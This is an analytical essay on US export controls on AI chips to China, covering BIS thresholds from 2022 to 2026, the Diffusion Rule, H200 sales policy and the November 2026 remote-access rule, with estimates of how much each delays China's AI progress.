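China's lag behind the US in AI may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that it could reach nine months as American companies make distillation harder and Chinese companies lose access to rented chips. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

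People draw opposite conclusions from a lag this long. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said that because the United States was only six to nine months ahead, "every month counts". This makes sense if being first brings a lasting advantage. But if the worry is what China could do with a model as capable as Claude Mythos, the lead only delays the problem by about half a year.

The Chinese government may have different goals for AI from the US. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) finds that officials in Beijing talk less about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and more about industrial uses. They want AI to add more than $1 trillion of value to other industries by 2030. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan said China is competing on efficient models, adoption and AI in physical products such as robots. A factory that uses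 AI to find faulty parts needs a model that is good enough for that task, whether or not a US company has a better one. ChinaTalk estimates that China's current demand is equivalent to 237,000 H100s running non-stop, about 5 per cent of the computing power that IFP thinks China has. China already had 602 million users of generative AI at the end of 2025.

The US and China also compete through AI adoption. Their carmakers sell in the same markets, and a country that grows faster can spend more on its military. But a company can compete with adequate AI and better batteries, so the gap between the two countries' best models is a poor measure of which country is ahead in this competition.

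Automated AI research is the most difficult case. If a model can improve AI methods without human researchers, its owner gains a new source of algorithmic progress, and each improvement makes all of the owner's compatible chips more useful, including the old ones. Reaching that level for the first time is an absolute milestone. A country that reaches it a year after a rival still gains the capability, and if such systems are hard to control, they are dangerous regardless of which country built them first.

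The outcome depends on how much progress requires experiments. If progress mostly takes good ideas, 115,000 copies of a capable model could produce a great deal of it, and 950,000 might add little more. If each idea needs a large test run, the country with eight times the computing power will pull ahead quickly. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest past gains appeared only at scale, which supports the second possibility, though their experiments used very small models.

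### What Nvidia and Beijing want

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" the United States in chipmaking. If he is right, refusing to sell Nvidia's chips to China would achieve little, because Chinese companies could make their own. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the claim because it wants to sell there. McGuire disputes it, pointing out that Huawei's best chip at the time had slightly worse specifications than an H100 and probably performed much worse in practice. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent in 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory.

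China seems willing to give up some computing power now to avoid depending on the United States later, which doesn't fit the view that current computing power matters most. In January 2026, the United States made it possible to sell H200s to China, but Chinese customs officials received orders to block them, according to AI Central. The US Commerce Secretary said in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from such sales. The Chinese government wanted companies to buy domestic chips instead, and TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic chips will take nearly 90 per cent of the country's high-end market in 2026.

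It could do so partly because companies had other sources. AI Central reports that Beijing told them to buy Nvidia chips only for their overseas operations. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but American officials returned every application without acting on it. Hindustan Times adds that a large number of H200s are said to be in storage in Hong Kong, and that Beijing could let them into the mainland if the shortage worsens. The chips would be old by American standards by that point.

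### Fixed limits on chips, 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022. The rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100, with a TPP of 4,992, was just above the TPP limit. Nvidia then made the A800, with the same arithmetic speed but slower links, and legally sold it to China.

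In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that BIS instead adopted performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area. This stopped companies from avoiding the rule by combining many small chips that were each below the limit. BIS said the 2022 and 2023 rules were meant to restrict China's access to advanced chips critical for military advantage.

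The TPP limit is an absolute threshold, but it suits a relative goal. An H100 has 3.3 times the TPP that the limit allows, and Nvidia's newer B300, with a TPP of 54,000, has 11 times the limit. The gap grew without BIS having to change the limit, because American chips improved while the best legal chip for China stayed the same. In the 1990s, officials had to keep raising their limits on computers because machines whose export they couldn't control overtook those limits. The AI chip limits have lasted longer because few companies can make such chips.

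However, a fixed chip limit doesn't keep a buyer below a fixed capability, because better algorithms raise what each permitted chip can do and the buyer can use more chips. DeepSeek, with its 30,000 H20s, was an example of both. By December 2024, BIS had new rules that the law firm Squire Patton Boggs described as aimed at "delaying" China's development of advanced AI, which is a more modest aim than preventing it.

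### A threshold tied to open models

In its last week, the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule. Besides limiting chip exports to most of the world, the rule would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The requirement started at 10^26 training operations but exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the largest open-weight model. For example, the release of an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would have raised the threshold to that level.

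This threshold is based on the models anyone can download, rather than on the frontier or a level of danger. Once a model of a given quality is available everywhere, stopping a company from exporting a similar one protects nobody. Goodman and colleagues used the same reasoning in 1995 when they advised against controlling computers that any buyer could find. But the rule measured models by training compute, and a newer model trained with less compute may be more capable than an older open one. The rule could therefore have exempted a closed model better than any available for download.

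The rule also shows that a relative threshold can't track absolute danger. If an open model had made it easy to create a pathogen, the control would have stopped applying to closed models of the same size, even though the danger would have been greater than before.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and in November 2026 BIS formally removed most of it, including the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

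### Half of American sales

In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would deny licences to export H200s and similar chips to China. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application separately if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and the exporter must certify that the sales won't delay any American order. Total shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of its shipments to American customers. BIS said these conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's capabilities or supply.

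The TPP limit is a fixed number, while the limit on shipments to China is relative, at half the number shipped to American customers. Nvidia had shipped about 4 million Hopper chips outside China by late 2025. If 72 per cent of them went to American customers, in line with AI computing power generally, the cap would allow China to buy about 1.4 million. Those chips would provide computing power equal to almost a third of IFP's estimate of China's total. The cap would therefore do little to preserve the United States' eightfold lead, although the United States would also have newer chips that China couldn't buy.

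Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* opposed such sales in advance, arguing that H200s, though no longer the best chips, are almost six times as powerful as the H20 and good enough to train frontier models throughout 2026. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says the US sent mixed signals about its aims because Congress was moving to restrict China's remote access to chips in the same month that the administration reopened direct sales. Selling chips that are only one generation old is hard to reconcile with a policy of keeping the largest possible lead.

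### Rented chips and the limit of November 2026

The latest rule, RIN 0694-AK50, took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that this equals 758 H100s or 223 B300s. The limit is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy each year without a licence.

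Unlike the earlier rules, this one directly affects legacy compute. For example, a data centre in Malaysia that installed its chips in 2024 now needs a licence to start renting them to a Chinese company above the limit (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The Chip Security Act, by contrast, wouldn't cover an old chip that stays where it is.

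The new rule requires suppliers to obtain records of a data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. This works for companies that want to keep buying American chips, but it does nothing about chips already in China or owners who no longer need a supplier.

At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 758 H100s perform 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. That is about three quarters of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3 and a ninth of that used to train GPT-4. With the methods of late 2026, the same run would be equivalent to about one and a half times GPT-4's training compute even if training efficiency has only doubled every year since GPT-4's release, and to over six times if it has tripled every year.

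The next table shows how the allowance grows in effect if BIS leaves it unchanged. The middle columns give the number of operations needed to produce an equally good model with the methods of November 2026. The last column gives the number of H100s that would preserve the original limit on capability if efficiency triples every year.

| Years after November 2026 | Efficiency ×2 a year | ×3 a year | ×6 a year | H100s for the same capability (×3) |
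|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 758 |
| 1 | 4.7 × 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 253 |
| 2 | 9.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^25 | 84 |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 28 |

To keep Chinese companies below a dangerous level of capability, officials would have to cut the limit from 12 million TPP to about 440,000 within three years. If they cared only about preserving the US lead over China, they could instead raise the limit in step with the largest American clusters. The current limit is less than a two-thousandth of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. BIS has no schedule for either change.

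The limit also applies separately to each data centre, unless several share their work through a network. A Chinese company could in principle rent 750 H100s in each of 20 unconnected data centres, for a total of 15,000. It couldn't easily use them for one large training run, but it could run many small experiments or thousands of copies of a small model. In the relative argument, total computing power matters partly because of such uses.

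### How much delay the rule buys

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how many months later China reaches a given amount of computing in clusters large enough for frontier training. In its model, every 10 percentage points of rented capacity that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. The six months in the article's title would therefore require the rule to stop roughly half of the rented capacity.

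A simpler calculation from IFP's figures gives a similar answer. If China lost all of its rented capacity, it would have 6.0 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 instead of 8.8 million. If its stock doubles every year, the loss would delay it by nearly seven months. But algorithms also improve. If their efficiency triples every year, China's effective compute grows sixfold a year, and the same loss would delay it by only about two and a half months. ChinaTalk likewise expects a smaller effect on models than on computing power.

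Measuring delay in months is useful for both relative and absolute thresholds. In a race, the leader can use those months to extend its lead if it keeps advancing. The delay also gives people more time to prepare for a harm that begins at a fixed capability.

Chinese companies have already felt the effects of reduced chip supply. Tencent's president told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow down, Hindustan Times reports. The largest companies can fall back on stockpiled Nvidia chips, but smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have fewer in reserve. A sudden cut in new supply therefore makes old chips more valuable to the companies that own them.

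Several gaps could weaken the rule. It exempts data centres that serve only systems for recommending products or content. ChinaTalk notes that DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It adds that BIS will have to decide which of that customer's work counts as recommendation. The rule's text also does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia.

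The legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the House has passed a revised version, but the bill has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS can legally impose every part of the rule without that law. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the limit.

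Enforcement also depends on politics. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will apply the rule firmly, after President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, who had stepped down during a scandal involving diverted chips. But suppliers have reacted as though it will. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks have paused loans for related data centres.

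Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. The rule requires a licence for sales of such chips within Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer is part of an American company. If operators sell without a licence, chips now held at a few known sites in Johor could end up in many smaller data centres with unrecorded owners.
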